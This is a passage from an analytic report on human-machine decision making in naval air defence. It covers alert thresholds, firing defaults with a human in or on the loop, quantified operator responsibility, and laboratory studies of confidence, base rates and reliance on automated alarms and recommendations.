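So an operator whose own evidence scores 2.5 should fire if the machine has flagged the contact and hold fire if it hasn't. Responding to the same evidence in opposite ways is the right use of a second detector here, though an investigator might suspect automation bias. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggests that people tend to shift their thresholds in the right direction but by too little.

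### Setting the machine's threshold for the pair

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that the threshold at which a machine's errors do the least harm when it works alone is generally the wrong one for the human and machine together. They considered factories, flight decks and power plants, where an automatic monitor alerts a person who then checks the data, and they modelled the two as detectors with partly correlated noisy inputs. The pair's performance depended heavily on how the machine's threshold interacted with the way the person monitored.

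The table uses the example above to show the size of the effect. It assumes 100,000 contacts, 1,000 of them attackers, and an ideal operator with a d′ of 2 who adjusts his two thresholds perfectly. Both errors count equally.

| Machine's threshold | Attackers flagged | Harmless contacts flagged | Total alerts | Errors if the machine decides alone | Errors if the operator decides with its help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
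| Best for the machine alone | 46% | 0.12% | about 580 | 662 | 595 |
| Best for the pair | 66% | 0.6% | about 1,280 | 950 | 533 |
| The 90% and 5% machine | 90% | 5% | 5,850 | 5,050 | 655 |

The operator alone would make 951 errors. The machine that helps him most would make many errors without him, because it flags many harmless contacts, which he can then reject. If its designers had tuned it to make the fewest errors on its own, he would have seen fewer than half of the attackers.

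This calculation assumes that the operator never tires. If working through 5,850 alerts leaves him so little time for each that his d′ drops from 2 to 1, the last figure in the table rises from 655 to about 965 errors, slightly more than he would make without the machine. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could make large gains by setting the machine's threshold to suit the operator's workload. According to Wickens and Colcombe, Sorkin and Woods's analysis shows that the pair may do better than the human alone only when the machine's false-alarm rate is fairly low. They add that designers usually set the threshold low anyway, because they assume that a missed event is worse than a false alert.

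Acting on that assumption can backfire. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) gives the example of a smoke alarm set to react to the faintest smoke in order to save lives. If it goes off so often that people ignore it, more of them may miss a real fire than with a less sensitive alarm, even though the sensitive alarm detects more fires.

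The best setting may also differ between operators, in a direction that is hard to guess. Gadala and colleagues give the example of a collision alert for drivers. Novices overlook dangers, which favours a sensitive alert, but they may also brake hard at every false one, which favours a less sensitive alert. Whichever setting is better in dry weather might be worse in wet weather. In a spell-checking experiment, Gadala and colleagues found that the better threshold depended on the user's ability and the difficulty of the text. The same two arguments apply to a newly trained missile crew, and only trials with real crews could settle which effect is larger.

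The crew would gain more from seeing the machine's score than from any setting of its threshold. Douer and Meyer cite a result by Pollack and Madans for two detectors with independent evidence that keep all of their information and combine it in the best way:

joint d′ = √(d′_human² + d′_machine²)

With a d′ of 2 for the human and 2.9 for the machine, the joint d′ is about 3.5, and the pair would make about 424 errors instead of 533. The difference comes entirely from reducing a score to a yes or no. The figure of 424 assumes that the operator can combine the two numbers correctly in the time he has, which would be hard.

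### What happens when nobody answers

In these examples the operator always has time to decide. Suppose instead that he runs out of time in 30% of cases, using the machine that flags 90% of attackers and 5% of harmless contacts. When he has time, he approves 80% of flagged attackers and 10% of flagged harmless contacts, and his errors are independent of the machine's. Nobody fires on unflagged contacts.

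With a human in the loop, no answer means no shot. The pair fires on an attacker only if the machine flags it, the operator has time and he approves:

hit rate = 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 50.4%

false-engagement rate = 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.35%

With a human on the loop, no answer means that the system fires:

hit rate = 0.90 × (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30) = 77.4%

false-engagement rate = 0.05 × (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30) = 1.85%

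With the same machine and operator, changing the default raises the hit rate by about half and makes false engagements more than five times as frequent. Whether that is a good trade depends on the traffic, as the number of errors per 10,000 contacts shows.

| | 1% hostile: missed attacks | 1% hostile: false engagements | 50% hostile: missed attacks | 50% hostile: false engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
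| Machine alone | 10 | 495 | 500 | 250 |
| Human on the loop | 23 | 183 | 1,130 | 93 |
| Human in the loop | 50 | 35 | 2,480 | 18 |

An on-the-loop system fires on every flagged contact that nobody had time to check, so a commander who chooses one is treating an unchecked alert as sufficient evidence to fire. When 1% of contacts are hostile, moving the human from in the loop to on the loop stops 27 more attackers and adds 148 false engagements, or 5.5 for each additional attacker stopped. When half are hostile, it stops 1,350 more attackers and adds 75 false engagements, or one for every 18 additional attackers stopped. These ratios are the odds that an alert is false. The ordinary firing rule applies, with the alert's predictive value as the probability of attack. At a predictive value of 15%, as in the first case, firing by default makes sense only if a missed attack is more than 5.5 times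 as bad as a false engagement. At 95%, as in the second, it makes sense unless a false engagement is more than 18 times as bad as a missed attack.

The calculation assumes that the operator runs out of time equally often with attackers and with harmless contacts, which is unlikely because fast missiles leave less time than airliners do. Suppose he runs out of time with half of the flagged attackers but only a tenth of the flagged harmless contacts. Even when only 1% of all contacts are hostile, almost half of the alerts he can't check in time are then real, and firing by default adds about 1.1 false engagements for each extra attacker engaged, down from 5.5. He can also run out of time more often with harmless contacts, for example when a large friendly formation returns at once and overwhelms him with false alerts. A system could use this information by varying its default with the type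 of contact, firing unless stopped at anything with a missile's speed and waiting for approval with anything that might be an aircraft.

When half of the contacts are hostile and the errors are equally bad, the machine alone makes the fewest errors in the table, 750 against 1,223 and 2,498. This is partly because this operator keeps the same approval rates in both situations. If he adjusted his threshold to the higher base rate and always had time, he would approve 99% of flagged attackers and 62% of flagged harmless contacts, and the pair would make about 690 errors. A good operator can still improve slightly on the machine in such a war, but not if he is often too late.

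### When both look at the same track

The figures above hold only if the operator's errors are independent of the machine's. Independence is plausible if the machine uses radar and the operator has a camera, but much less plausible if both rely on the same radar track. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, note that the two sources must be imperfectly correlated, because otherwise one would be redundant.

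For two equally good detectors, the cost of correlation has a simple formula. If ρ is the correlation between their scores among contacts of the same kind, and each has a sensitivity of d′, then:

joint d′ = d′ × √[2/(1 + ρ)]

Two independent detectors, each with a d′ of 2, have a joint d′ of 2.83. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the joint d′ falls to 2.31. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 2.05, so the second detector adds almost nothing.

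A human check is least reliable on the contacts for which a force most wants it. Suppose half of the machine's false alarms come from a fault in the track, such as a wrong altitude or another aircraft's IFF reply, and the operator sees the same faulty data. He approves 90% of those and, as before, 10% of the other false alarms, so he now approves half of all false alarms. The false-engagement rate rises from 0.35% to 1.75% with a human in the loop, and from 1.85% to 3.25% with a human on the loop. If the operator's performance on attackers stays the same and 1% of contacts are hostile, the chance that a contact is hostile when both he and the machine call it hostile falls from 59% to 23%.

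When an operator and a machine tend to make the same errors, they agree more often, and the crew can easily mistake that agreement for confirmation. Separate sensors don't fully solve the problem. If the machine's designers and the operator's instructors both treat silence on military channels as suspicious, the operator and the machine will still be wrong about the same airliners. The operator needs information that would be different if the machine were mistaken, such as a camera picture, a pilot's voice or a call to the civil control centre.

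### Measuring how much the human contributes

If an operator approves nearly everything the machine flags, it is fair to ask whether he is deciding anything. Douer and Meyer built their Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, to answer this with a number. It uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Let X be the human's choice to engage or abort, and Y the machine's label. The entropy of X is:

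H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

It equals one bit when engaging and aborting are equally likely, and approaches zero when one of them is almost certain. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about the human's choice that remains once the machine's label is known. The model defines the human's share of causal responsibility as:

human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The operator's share is 0 if the label always determines his choice, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if his choice is independent of the label. Suppose the machine flags half of the contacts and the operator follows its label 90% of the time, whichever label it gives. Then H(X) is one bit, H(X|Y) is 0.47 bits, and his share is 47%. If he follows the label 99% of the time, his share is 8%.

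To predict the share for a weapon system, Douer and Meyer assume that the human is rational and knows exactly how good the machine is. They also assume that human and machine have uncorrelated evidence and give errors the same weights, that conditions stay constant, and that time doesn't matter. The human may overrule either label. In their main example, 20% of contacts are targets, and failing to engage a target is one and a half times as bad as engaging something harmless.

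In the results, the human's share of responsibility depends mainly on the ratio of the machine's sensitivity (d′) to the human's. When the machine's d′ is more than twice the human's, the human share falls below 20%, and above three times it is close to zero. When the machine's d′ is less than a third of the human's, the human is almost fully responsible. If both are equally sensitive, the human share is 40–60% when both are good and 60–80% when both are poor. The share is higher when both are poor because a rational operator barely adjusts his threshold in response to a poor machine's label and relies on his own poor evidence, so a large human share doesn't show that the pair decides well.

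Their formulas also cover the case where the machine is far better than the operator. If the human's d′ is 1 and the machine's is 3, he should approve more than 99% of the attackers that the machine flags, but also 96% of the harmless contacts it flags. Under these assumptions, an operator who approves almost everything the machine flags is acting correctly, and telling him to be more vigilant would make the results worse. Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be misleading and futile unless he has information of his own or some ability that the machine lacks.

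This is a serious argument, but it relies on the model's normal curves, in which the machine's advantage is spread evenly over all contacts. A real machine may be excellent on most traffic and hopeless on one kind that its designers didn't foresee but a person with a radio recognises at once. An average d′ doesn't show this weakness, and an operator who has learned from the average to approve everything the machine recommends will approve its recommendations on those contacts too.

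Douer and Meyer also applied the model to a human and a machine with different thresholds, using three ratios of sensitivity (d′). When the machine's d′ was a third of the human's, the human share was very high whatever the thresholds. When it was three times the human's, the share was below 10% with similar thresholds but rose to 40–50% when the human's β (the strength of evidence he requires) was more than ten times larger or smaller than the machine's. At a ratio of 1.5, with neither detector very good, different thresholds made an even bigger difference. A rational operator therefore relies less on a machine that is more sensitive than he is if its threshold reflects priorities different from his own.

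In air defence, such a gap can open even when everyone agrees about costs. The 90% and 5% machine has a β of 1.7. If the two errors are equally costly, that is close to right when half of the contacts are hostile, but when only 1% are, the operator's β should be 99, which is 58 times the machine's. A machine tuned for war therefore leaves a peacetime operator with a great deal to reject, which raises his causal share. This should not count as an improvement in human control, since a force could get the same increase by deliberately setting the machine badly.

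### Influence, blame and the rare veto

In-the-loop and on-the-loop systems can have the same human share under this model, because it assumes the operator always has time to get the result he wants, whatever the default. With the 90% and 5% machine, a 1% base rate and an operator who approves 80% of flagged attackers and 10% of flagged harmless contacts, the human share is 46% in both systems. If he runs out of time in 30% of cases, it is 49% in the loop and 33% on the loop. An in-the-loop operator's measured influence therefore rises slightly when he is often too late to answer, because the formula counts each shot blocked by his silence as if he had decided to block it.

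The operator's share also doesn't distinguish good judgement from random choice. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin has a share of 100%. Suppose another operator faces 2,000 contacts, of which the machine flags 1,000, and follows its label every time except once, when he refuses to fire on a flagged airliner. His share is about 0.6%, and it would be the same if he had mistakenly vetoed firing on a real attacker instead. To judge the operator's value, a force has to compare the expected harm with and without him, taking into account how much harm each kind of error does. One veto in a thousand alerts may justify his post if it saves 290 passengers. Experiments would be needed to test whether he would still make that veto after 999 routine approvals.

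An operator's small causal share in an outcome doesn't settle whether he is to blame either. Douer and Meyer distinguish *role responsibility*, the duties a person has to answer for, from *causal responsibility*, his actual influence on outcomes. Having little influence excuses an operator if the reason is that the machine is much better than he is, but not if he had a camera and never looked at it. The machine also isn't morally responsible for the remaining share, because engineers chose its algorithm and a commander chose to deploy it in that traffic.

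Investigators cannot judge a single event by an average over many decisions. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore propose two further measures. The first estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the human. It compares the probabilities he should have reached from all the evidence with those he would have reached from the machine's label alone and from his own observations alone. The second measures how reasonable his action was given everything he knew at the time.

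In their worked example, 20% of cases are real signals, and the machine has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and the human 1.5. A correct decision gains 10 points, a false positive loses 10 and a miss loses 20. The machine reports a signal, which by itself makes a real signal about 72% likely. The human's own observation alone would put the probability at 1%, and the two combined put it at 8%. He rejects the machine's warning, which turns out to be correct. By their measure, the human supplied 79% of the information, so the decision was largely his. Rejecting the warning was still reasonable, because it had an expected value of 7.6 points, compared with −8.4 for accepting it, although it would be wrong 8% of the time.

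An air defence inquiry could apply the same reasoning to an operator who vetoes a correct alert and loses part of his ship. It would need the machine's real error rates, a fair estimate of the base rate that day and a record of what was on his screen. Douer and Meyer hope such calculations can protect people from becoming "moral crumple zones", M. C. Elish's term for humans who take the blame when a system fails.

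A weakness of the reasonableness score is that it depends on the units of the payoffs, because it takes the exponential of the difference in expected value between the chosen action and the best one. In the worked example, accepting the warning scores practically zero, but it would score 20% if every payoff were divided by ten, which wouldn't change the choice. An inquiry would do better to report the probabilities and expected losses, and let people argue about the losses assigned to each outcome.

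## Experiments on how people identify contacts

The formulas for the best threshold assume an operator who weighs his evidence correctly, adjusts to the traffic around him and knows how far to trust his own judgement. Researchers have tested each of these assumptions, mostly on novices. Few of the experiments made one kind of error more serious than the other.

### Confidence and accuracy

Adams-White, Wheatcroft and Jump (2018), in *Measuring Decision Accuracy and Confidence of Mock Air Defence Operators*, put 60 people from the University of Liverpool in the role of an air defence operator on a warship. None had naval experience. The ship was enforcing a no-fly zone between two countries in dispute over water, and the participants watched a simulated radar screen showing a coastline, a border and an air lane. For each of 30 decisions, they had 20 seconds to choose one of three options and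 rate their confidence in the choice from 0 to 5. Four experienced naval warfare specialists had agreed beforehand which option was best. Participants scored one point for choosing that option and none for choosing another.

The participants chose the best of three options 45% of the time. Guessing would have given 33%, although Adams-White and colleagues describe the result as just below chance. More worryingly, participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, averaging 72% and 71% of the maximum respectively. *Measuring the Meta and Cognitive abilities of Air Defence Operators* (Adams-White, Wheatcroft and Jump, 2017), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports an average correlation of 0.02 between a participant's confidence and accuracy.

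These figures show that a commander who asked "how sure are you?" would have learned almost nothing from the answer. Swets and Birdsall's finding that people make better use of graded reports than of a plain yes or no therefore may not carry over to air defence, because it depends on the grades containing some information. A rating of 3.5 out of 5 isn't a probability, however, so the figures don't show that participants thought they had a 70% chance of being right.

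Novices might not know enough to tell when they are wrong. To check this, Adams-White gave the same task to 22 Principal Warfare Officers, the main decision makers in a Royal Navy operations room, for the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Decision Accuracy and Decision Confidence of Air Defence Operators* (2019). The officers had recently qualified for the role and had spent an average of nine years in the navy.

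| | 60 novices | 22 warfare officers | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-criticality decisions right, out of 10 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Medium-criticality decisions right, out of 10 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Low-criticality decisions right, out of 10 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Confidence when right | 71% | 90% | |
| Confidence when wrong | 72% | 90% | |

On average, the officers got 14.3 of the 30 decisions right and the novices 13.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The officers were much more confident, but no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

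Criticality here means how much harm a wrong decision could do. Both groups did better on the more critical decisions, and Adams-White and colleagues suggest that people give these more attention and effort. The experiment can't establish this, because the more critical decisions also involved different questions and options. When a new track appeared from the data link, for example, participants could examine the information, confirm that the track was following the air lane, or have the team investigate it with every sensor, though a sensible crew might do all three. When an aircraft entered the no-fly zone, they could send fighters to identify it, keep issuing warnings, or order an attack, which are much easier to tell apart. To find out whether higher stakes improve judgement, an experimenter would have to keep the question the same and change only the consequences.

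The officers scored lower on the least critical decisions than they would have by guessing. With 22 people, that could be bad luck. The trained officers may also have disagreed with the four specialists about routine steps, in which case the scores partly measure agreement with the answer key. Adams-White suggests that the officers may have been "fighting" a scenario that didn't behave as they expected, and so couldn't use their experience.

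The scoring also doesn't separate the two errors that matter most in air defence, firing too soon and firing too late, from other mistakes. At several points a participant could order an attack on an unidentified aircraft. Near the end, he could go on reading warnings when an armed aircraft showing hostile intent was ten nautical miles from the ships. If the specialists preferred another option, he lost one point for either choice, the same as for picking the wrong sensor check. The totals therefore don't show whether novices or officers tend towards either error. The thesis prints the full list of decisions and options, so someone with the original answers could rescore them to find out.

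The rules of engagement left participants little room to set their own threshold for firing. They could attack only after a hostile act, in self-defence, or against a visually identified armed aircraft that ignored warnings in the no-fly zone. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether people can apply such rules in 20 seconds than of how they weigh a false engagement against a missed attack.

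Workload and time pressure had little clear effect on accuracy. Novices who made the 30 decisions in 20 minutes got 13.8 right on average, compared with 14.9 for those who had 45 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups' ratings of their overall workload didn't differ significantly either, so the shorter session may not have been busy enough to test the effect of workload. When Adams-White halved the time for each decision to ten seconds, it mainly changed how demanding participants found the task. People who regularly played video games were more confident than others but generally no more accurate. Novices who disliked ambiguity did somewhat worse in the original experiment, though this accounted for only about 12% of the variation in scores.

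Adams-White cites research by Desender and colleagues in which people sought more information when they felt unsure, whether or not they were right. If operators behave the same way, one who is confidently wrong is the least likely to recheck the evidence that would correct him.

Adams-White also tried to train people to judge their own accuracy. Thirty novices saw a short presentation about matching confidence to accuracy, then went through their practice answers with her. She compared them with 30 people from the earlier experiment. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from about zero to about 0.1, and accuracy didn't change. Trained participants were more confident when right (80%, against 74% for the others), but also slightly more confident when wrong (78% against 74%, a difference that could be chance). The thesis's summary of the experiment says the training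 lowered confidence in wrong answers, but its own figures show no such drop. The training seems mainly to have made people more confident. Adams-White tested it only on novices, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would help serving officers.

### Recognising a familiar pattern

After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, the US Navy began to study real crews more closely in a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. In a study published in 1996, George Kaempf, Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed officers from Aegis ships about incidents they had been through. They found that the officers' main difficulty was working out what was happening. The officers seldom compared several courses of action, as someone choosing from three printed options has to, because once they recognised the type of situation they usually knew what to do.

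Klein calls this *recognition-primed decision making*, a model that he and his colleagues first developed from interviews with firefighters. A person sees that a situation resembles ones he has met before. From the resemblance, he knows which cues to watch, what should happen next and what action normally works. If he has time, he imagines carrying out that action to check for problems, and considers a different action only if he finds a problem. An air defence officer who sees a contact climb steadily from a civil airport and join an air lane might recognise it as an airliner and expect it to level off. If it turns towards the ship and descends instead, he has a reason to reconsider.

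When no familiar pattern fits, officers build a story to explain what they have seen. Suppose a contact took off from a military airfield, is flying along a civil route and doesn't answer the radio. One story is that a fighter pilot is imitating an airliner. Another is that an airliner left an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft, and its pilot is listening to a different frequency. Each story gives the officers something to check, such as the timetable or the contact's civil IFF code.

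Stories can mislead because people are good at explaining away cues that don't fit. If an officer believes a contact is hostile, he may put its slow speed down to fuel saving, its civil code to deception and its steady climb to a delayed attack. Each excuse is plausible by itself, but if each independently has a one in five chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.8%. A rival story that needs only one excuse, with a one in twenty chance of being true, would be about six times as probable if the two stories were equally likely to begin with. An officer who dismisses each cue before considering the next doesn't see how improbable his excuses have become in combination.

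The same habit can lead to a missed attack. An officer who has decided that a contact is an airliner can blame its silence on a broken radio, its descent on a nearby airport and its turn on bad weather.

Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and colleagues developed training for this problem as part of the Navy's research. They taught officers to notice the assumptions behind a story, and to imagine that the story had proved false and explain how. Adams-White cites their 1998 work as evidence that training in critical thinking improves officers' awareness of the situation. In her own training, she told people to match their confidence to their accuracy, whereas Cohen and Freeman gave them a way to find out what might be wrong, and this difference may matter.

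Michael Liebhaber and colleagues studied which cues US Navy officers use to rate the threat from an aircraft, and what happens when those cues conflict. The officers relied on familiar cues such as origin, IFF, radar emissions, altitude, speed and distance from an air lane. They seemed to start from a profile of what a given type of aircraft normally does, and to raise their rating as the contact departed from it. This method is quick and often good, but an officer may raise his rating several times for departures that share one innocent cause, such as an airliner's silence on military channels.

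These studies used people who knew the job, a great advantage over most laboratory work. But interviews depend on memory, and officers may describe a decision as more orderly than it was. Interviewers also can't work out error rates from memorable incidents, because they don't know how many contacts the same officers judged without incident. Threat ratings avoid some of these problems, but a wrong rating has no consequences for the officer, and an officer can rate an aircraft as highly threatening and still refuse to fire. The research therefore explains how officers form a belief about a contact much better than how sure they need to be before firing.

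### Adjusting to the base rate

An operator who recognises patterns well still has to allow for how common attackers are. In *Decision support improves information integration and criterion placement*, McCarley, Knight and Fletcher (2024) tested this with a simplified version of identifying military contacts. Participants read several scales, none of them conclusive, and decided which of two types of signal they were seeing. One type was more common, so to get the most answers right they had to require stronger evidence before choosing the rarer one. In some conditions the readings kept changing, so participants had to combine evidence over time as well as across scales.

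Participants sometimes had a computer aid that combined the readings and the base rate in the statistically ideal way. With the aid, they set their thresholds closer to the best ones and combined changing readings better. They still performed below the ideal, even though the aid had already done the calculation.

Participants aimed to be right as often as possible, so reporting a rare signal that wasn't there was as bad as missing one. McCarley and colleagues show that people have trouble adjusting to base rates, but they therefore don't show what happens when one error is worse than the other.

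Other laboratory work also suggests that people usually adjust their threshold too little when the base rate changes, much as they do when a machine labels a contact. This can greatly change the number of each kind of error while having little effect on the total. Suppose 200 of 1,000 contacts are attackers, the operator's sensitivity (d′) is 2 and the errors are equally bad. The best threshold is then 1.69. The table compares it with the threshold that would suit an equal mix of attackers and harmless contacts, and with one halfway between the two.

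| Operator's adjustment to the base rate | Threshold | Missed attacks | False engagements | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 32 | 127 | 159 |
| Half of what it should be | 1.35 | 51 | 71 | 123 |
| Full | 1.69 | 76 | 36 | 112 |

An operator who adjusts halfway makes only 10% more errors than an ideal operator, but about twice as many false engagements. If 800 of the 1,000 contacts were attackers, he would still make only 10% more errors, but he would miss about twice as many attacks. Operators who adjust too little will therefore tend to fire too readily when attackers are rare and hold fire too often when they are common. A commander who tracks only the overall error rate might not notice either problem.

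People have similar trouble when the consequences of errors change. In recognition-memory experiments framed as a security patrol, participants had to avoid either letting dangerous people go or harming innocent ones. They often made the error they were supposed to avoid, and feedback helped only moderately. The experiments are weak evidence about a crew with an airliner on its screen, because participants were judging whether they remembered something and their mistakes would harm no one. But they suggest that telling operators which error is worse may not be enough to move their thresholds to the right place.

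### When attackers are rare

Most contacts in peacetime are harmless, and an operator may watch thousands before he sees an attacker. Research on visual search suggests that he may then fail to recognise the attacker. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

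This seems to conflict with the finding that people adjust too little to base rates, mostly because the two results are judged by different standards of what counts as a serious error. People who adjust too little should say "yes" too often when targets are rare, but these volunteers said "no" too often. Someone who wants the most right answers should miss more targets when they are rare, like the operator in the earlier example, whose best threshold caught only 10% of attackers. The volunteers' 30% miss rate looks alarming because the images stood for baggage, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

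A crew that grows slower to call contacts hostile after months of harmless traffic may therefore be adjusting correctly, particularly if the contacts might be airliners. But the volunteers also gave up sooner and answered "no" faster when tools were rare, and no weighting of the two kinds of error can justify that. An operator who does this with radar tracks has less evidence, so he is worse at telling attackers from harmless contacts wherever he sets his threshold.

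The two effects call for different remedies. If operators stop looking too soon, a commander can require certain checks before anyone dismisses a contact. If their threshold is too high, practice with more frequent targets can lower it. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. Drills with simulated attackers might also reduce a missile crew's misses, but by lowering the threshold, they would probably make the crew more willing to fire on harmless contacts.

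The effect can also work in the opposite direction. Kyle Wilson and colleagues (2015) gave participants infrared training guns and told them to shoot people playing enemies but not those playing friends. Participants shot more friends when most of the people they met were enemies. The experiment was small and involved infantry-style shooting, where a participant may pull the trigger before he can stop himself. An air defence operator usually has longer to decide. Even so, the experiment tested a military task in which harmless contacts were rare, as they are for a crew when friendly aircraft return in the middle of a raid.

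### Too many contacts at once

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) studies operators who have more contacts than they can examine properly. Participants used a given rule to classify objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or non-hostile. The right answer therefore didn't depend on military experience, but they still made mistakes under time pressure. An initial experiment estimated how their hits and false alarms varied with the number of contacts they had to classify in a fixed time.

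Kaza and colleagues used those estimates to decide which contacts a machine should classify by itself and which it should pass to a person. For each contact, the machine compares the expected loss from classifying it alone with the expected loss from passing it on, given how busy the person would be. It passes on the contacts for which doing so reduces the expected loss most.

The worked example, which is a calculation and not part of the experiment, does weight the two errors differently. A false alarm counts as a loss of 8, a miss as 12 and each referral as 0.5. The machine should therefore call a contact hostile when the estimated probability that it is hostile exceeds 8/20, or 40%. At exactly 40%, the expected loss is 4.8 whichever answer the machine gives. Suppose a person with few contacts to examine would recognise 90% of attackers and wrongly flag 10% of harmless contacts. Referring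 the contact to this person would reduce the expected loss by 3.3, to about 1.5. If a heavier workload worsened these rates to 70% and 30%, the reduction would be only 1.4. For a contact with an estimated 2% chance of being hostile, referral even to the unhurried person would raise the expected loss from 0.24 to 1.3, mainly because the person would sometimes flag a harmless contact that the machine had classified correctly.

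In a second experiment, Kaza and colleagues compared this policy with one that took account of the machine's and the person's average performance but not of the evidence about each contact. Results were significantly better when the machine used that evidence to direct people's attention to doubtful contacts.

The method assumes that the person doesn't see the machine's evidence and doesn't consider why the machine has referred the contact to him. This could lead him to use the wrong base rate. In the worked example, 20% of all contacts are hostile, but the doubtful ones the machine refers to him might average 40%. If he assumes 20%, he will wait for evidence 2.7 times as strong as he needs, and so miss attackers he should have recognised. The machine could correct this by showing him how often the contacts it refers turn out to be hostile, though he would then have to adjust his threshold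 by the right amount.

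## Experiments on how people use a machine's advice

In the experiments by Kaza and colleagues, the person classified a contact without seeing the machine's label. Air defence operators usually see the label, and it helps them only if they give it the right weight. Much of the evidence on whether people do this comes from studies of alarms, the simplest kind of advice a machine can give.

### Obeying an alarm and trusting its silence

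In papers from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* means assuming that all is well while it is silent. In air defence, too much compliance leads to false engagements, and too much reliance leads to missed attacks. Operators may comply without relying, or rely without complying, so asking them how much they trust the system may not reveal which error they are likely to make.

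If Meyer is right, false alarms should make people slower to respond to an alarm, and misses should make them less willing to assume all is well when it is silent. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, tested the effect of false alarms. Participants did a tracking task while waiting for warnings, and earned bonuses or penalties based on how accurately they tracked and how fast they responded. They responded quickly when most warnings were real and usually slowly when few were. When the proportion of real warnings was in between, response times fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow. These strategies were close to the best possible under the experiment's payoffs.

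A slow response to an unreliable alarm can therefore be sensible. Suppose an operator loses 2 points by interrupting other work to check an alert, and 10 points by leaving a real threat unchecked. He should check at once only if more than 20% of alerts are real. If 1% of contacts are hostile, the machine that flags 90% of attackers and 5% of harmless contacts falls short of that, because only 15% of its alerts are real. But if he loses 100 points by leaving a real threat unchecked, the threshold drops to 2%, and he should check at once. An attack on a ship is much closer to the second case, so a crew that has learned from months of false alerts to check them late is probably making a mistake, even though people who did the same in the laboratory were not.

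Wickens and Colcombe tested what happens when designers accept more false alarms to reduce misses. Twelve student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, as a stand-in for flying, while an alert warned them of aircraft that would pass within three miles. The alert made as many false alarms as misses. Twelve other pilots did the same tasks with an alert that made four false alarms for every miss. The first two rows of the table are derived from the counts for the on-or-off version of each alert.

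| | Equal false alarms and misses | Four false alarms per miss |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that were right | 78% | 72% |
| Silences that were right | 71% | 82% |
| Pilots' sensitivity (d′) to conflicts | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Tracking error | 274 | 245 |

The pilots whose alert gave more false alarms did better at both tasks. Their better tracking fits Meyer's account, because a pilot whose alert rarely misses a conflict can ignore the traffic display and concentrate on flying. In some conditions these pilots also took about a second longer to respond, and Wickens and Colcombe think the delay let the pilots see each conflict develop further before deciding. But Wickens and Colcombe admit they can't fully explain such a large gain in sensitivity. Some of the gain may be due to chance, since each group had twelve different people.

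These results don't justify a very sensitive alarm in peacetime air defence. More than half of the aircraft in the experiment were on course for a conflict, so even the alert with more false alarms was right 72% of the time, nearly as often as the other alert. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending the result to systems whose alerts are usually false.

Other experiments disagree about which kind of error does more damage. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one, and did significantly worse when the aid was imperfect. Aids that missed conflicts seemed slightly worse than aids that gave false alarms, but the difference was marginal. In an experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), false alarms did more damage, reducing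 both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. One explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and conclude that the whole system is bad. If a missile crew reacts that way, a threshold meant to catch every attacker could make the crew slower to obey the alarm and lead it to keep checking contacts the machine has cleared.

An alarm can also indicate a level of confidence. According to the calculation for two independent detectors, a crew would gain more from seeing the machine's score than from any change in its threshold. Wickens and Colcombe tested a crude version, with a middle level that meant "maybe". It made the pilots no faster or more accurate overall. In the first group, tracking error was about 7% worse with it, and in the second, it made pilots less accurate at spotting conflicts when tracking was difficult. In a 1988 experiment by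 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, however, graded alarms helped people respond to the alarm when their other task was hard. The calculated gain is best treated as an upper limit, since the calculation leaves out the effort of interpreting the extra level.

### Advice on whom to shoot

An alarm draws attention to a contact, but some military aids also recommend what to do about it. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people match enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them, under time pressure. One aid only organised the relevant information, while three others recommended engagements and left participants varying amounts of choice. Each aid was sometimes wrong, and the researchers compared a more reliable version of each with a less reliable one.

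When the aids were right, people decided faster than they did alone. When the more reliable aids were wrong, accuracy fell more with the three that recommended engagements than with the one that organised information. With the less reliable aids, both types reduced accuracy. People can accept a recommendation without looking at the data behind it, and have more reason to do so if the recommendations are usually good.

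This harm is easy to miss in an average. Suppose an operator is right 80% of the time without an aid, 95% of the time when the aid is right and 60% when it is wrong. If the aid is right in four cases out of five, he is right 88% of the time overall, and a commander would reasonably call the aid a success. But suppose the aid's mistakes all involve allied aircraft with an unfamiliar transponder. Every error it adds is then a false engagement, and the operator is much worse at recognising those aircraft than he was without the aid.

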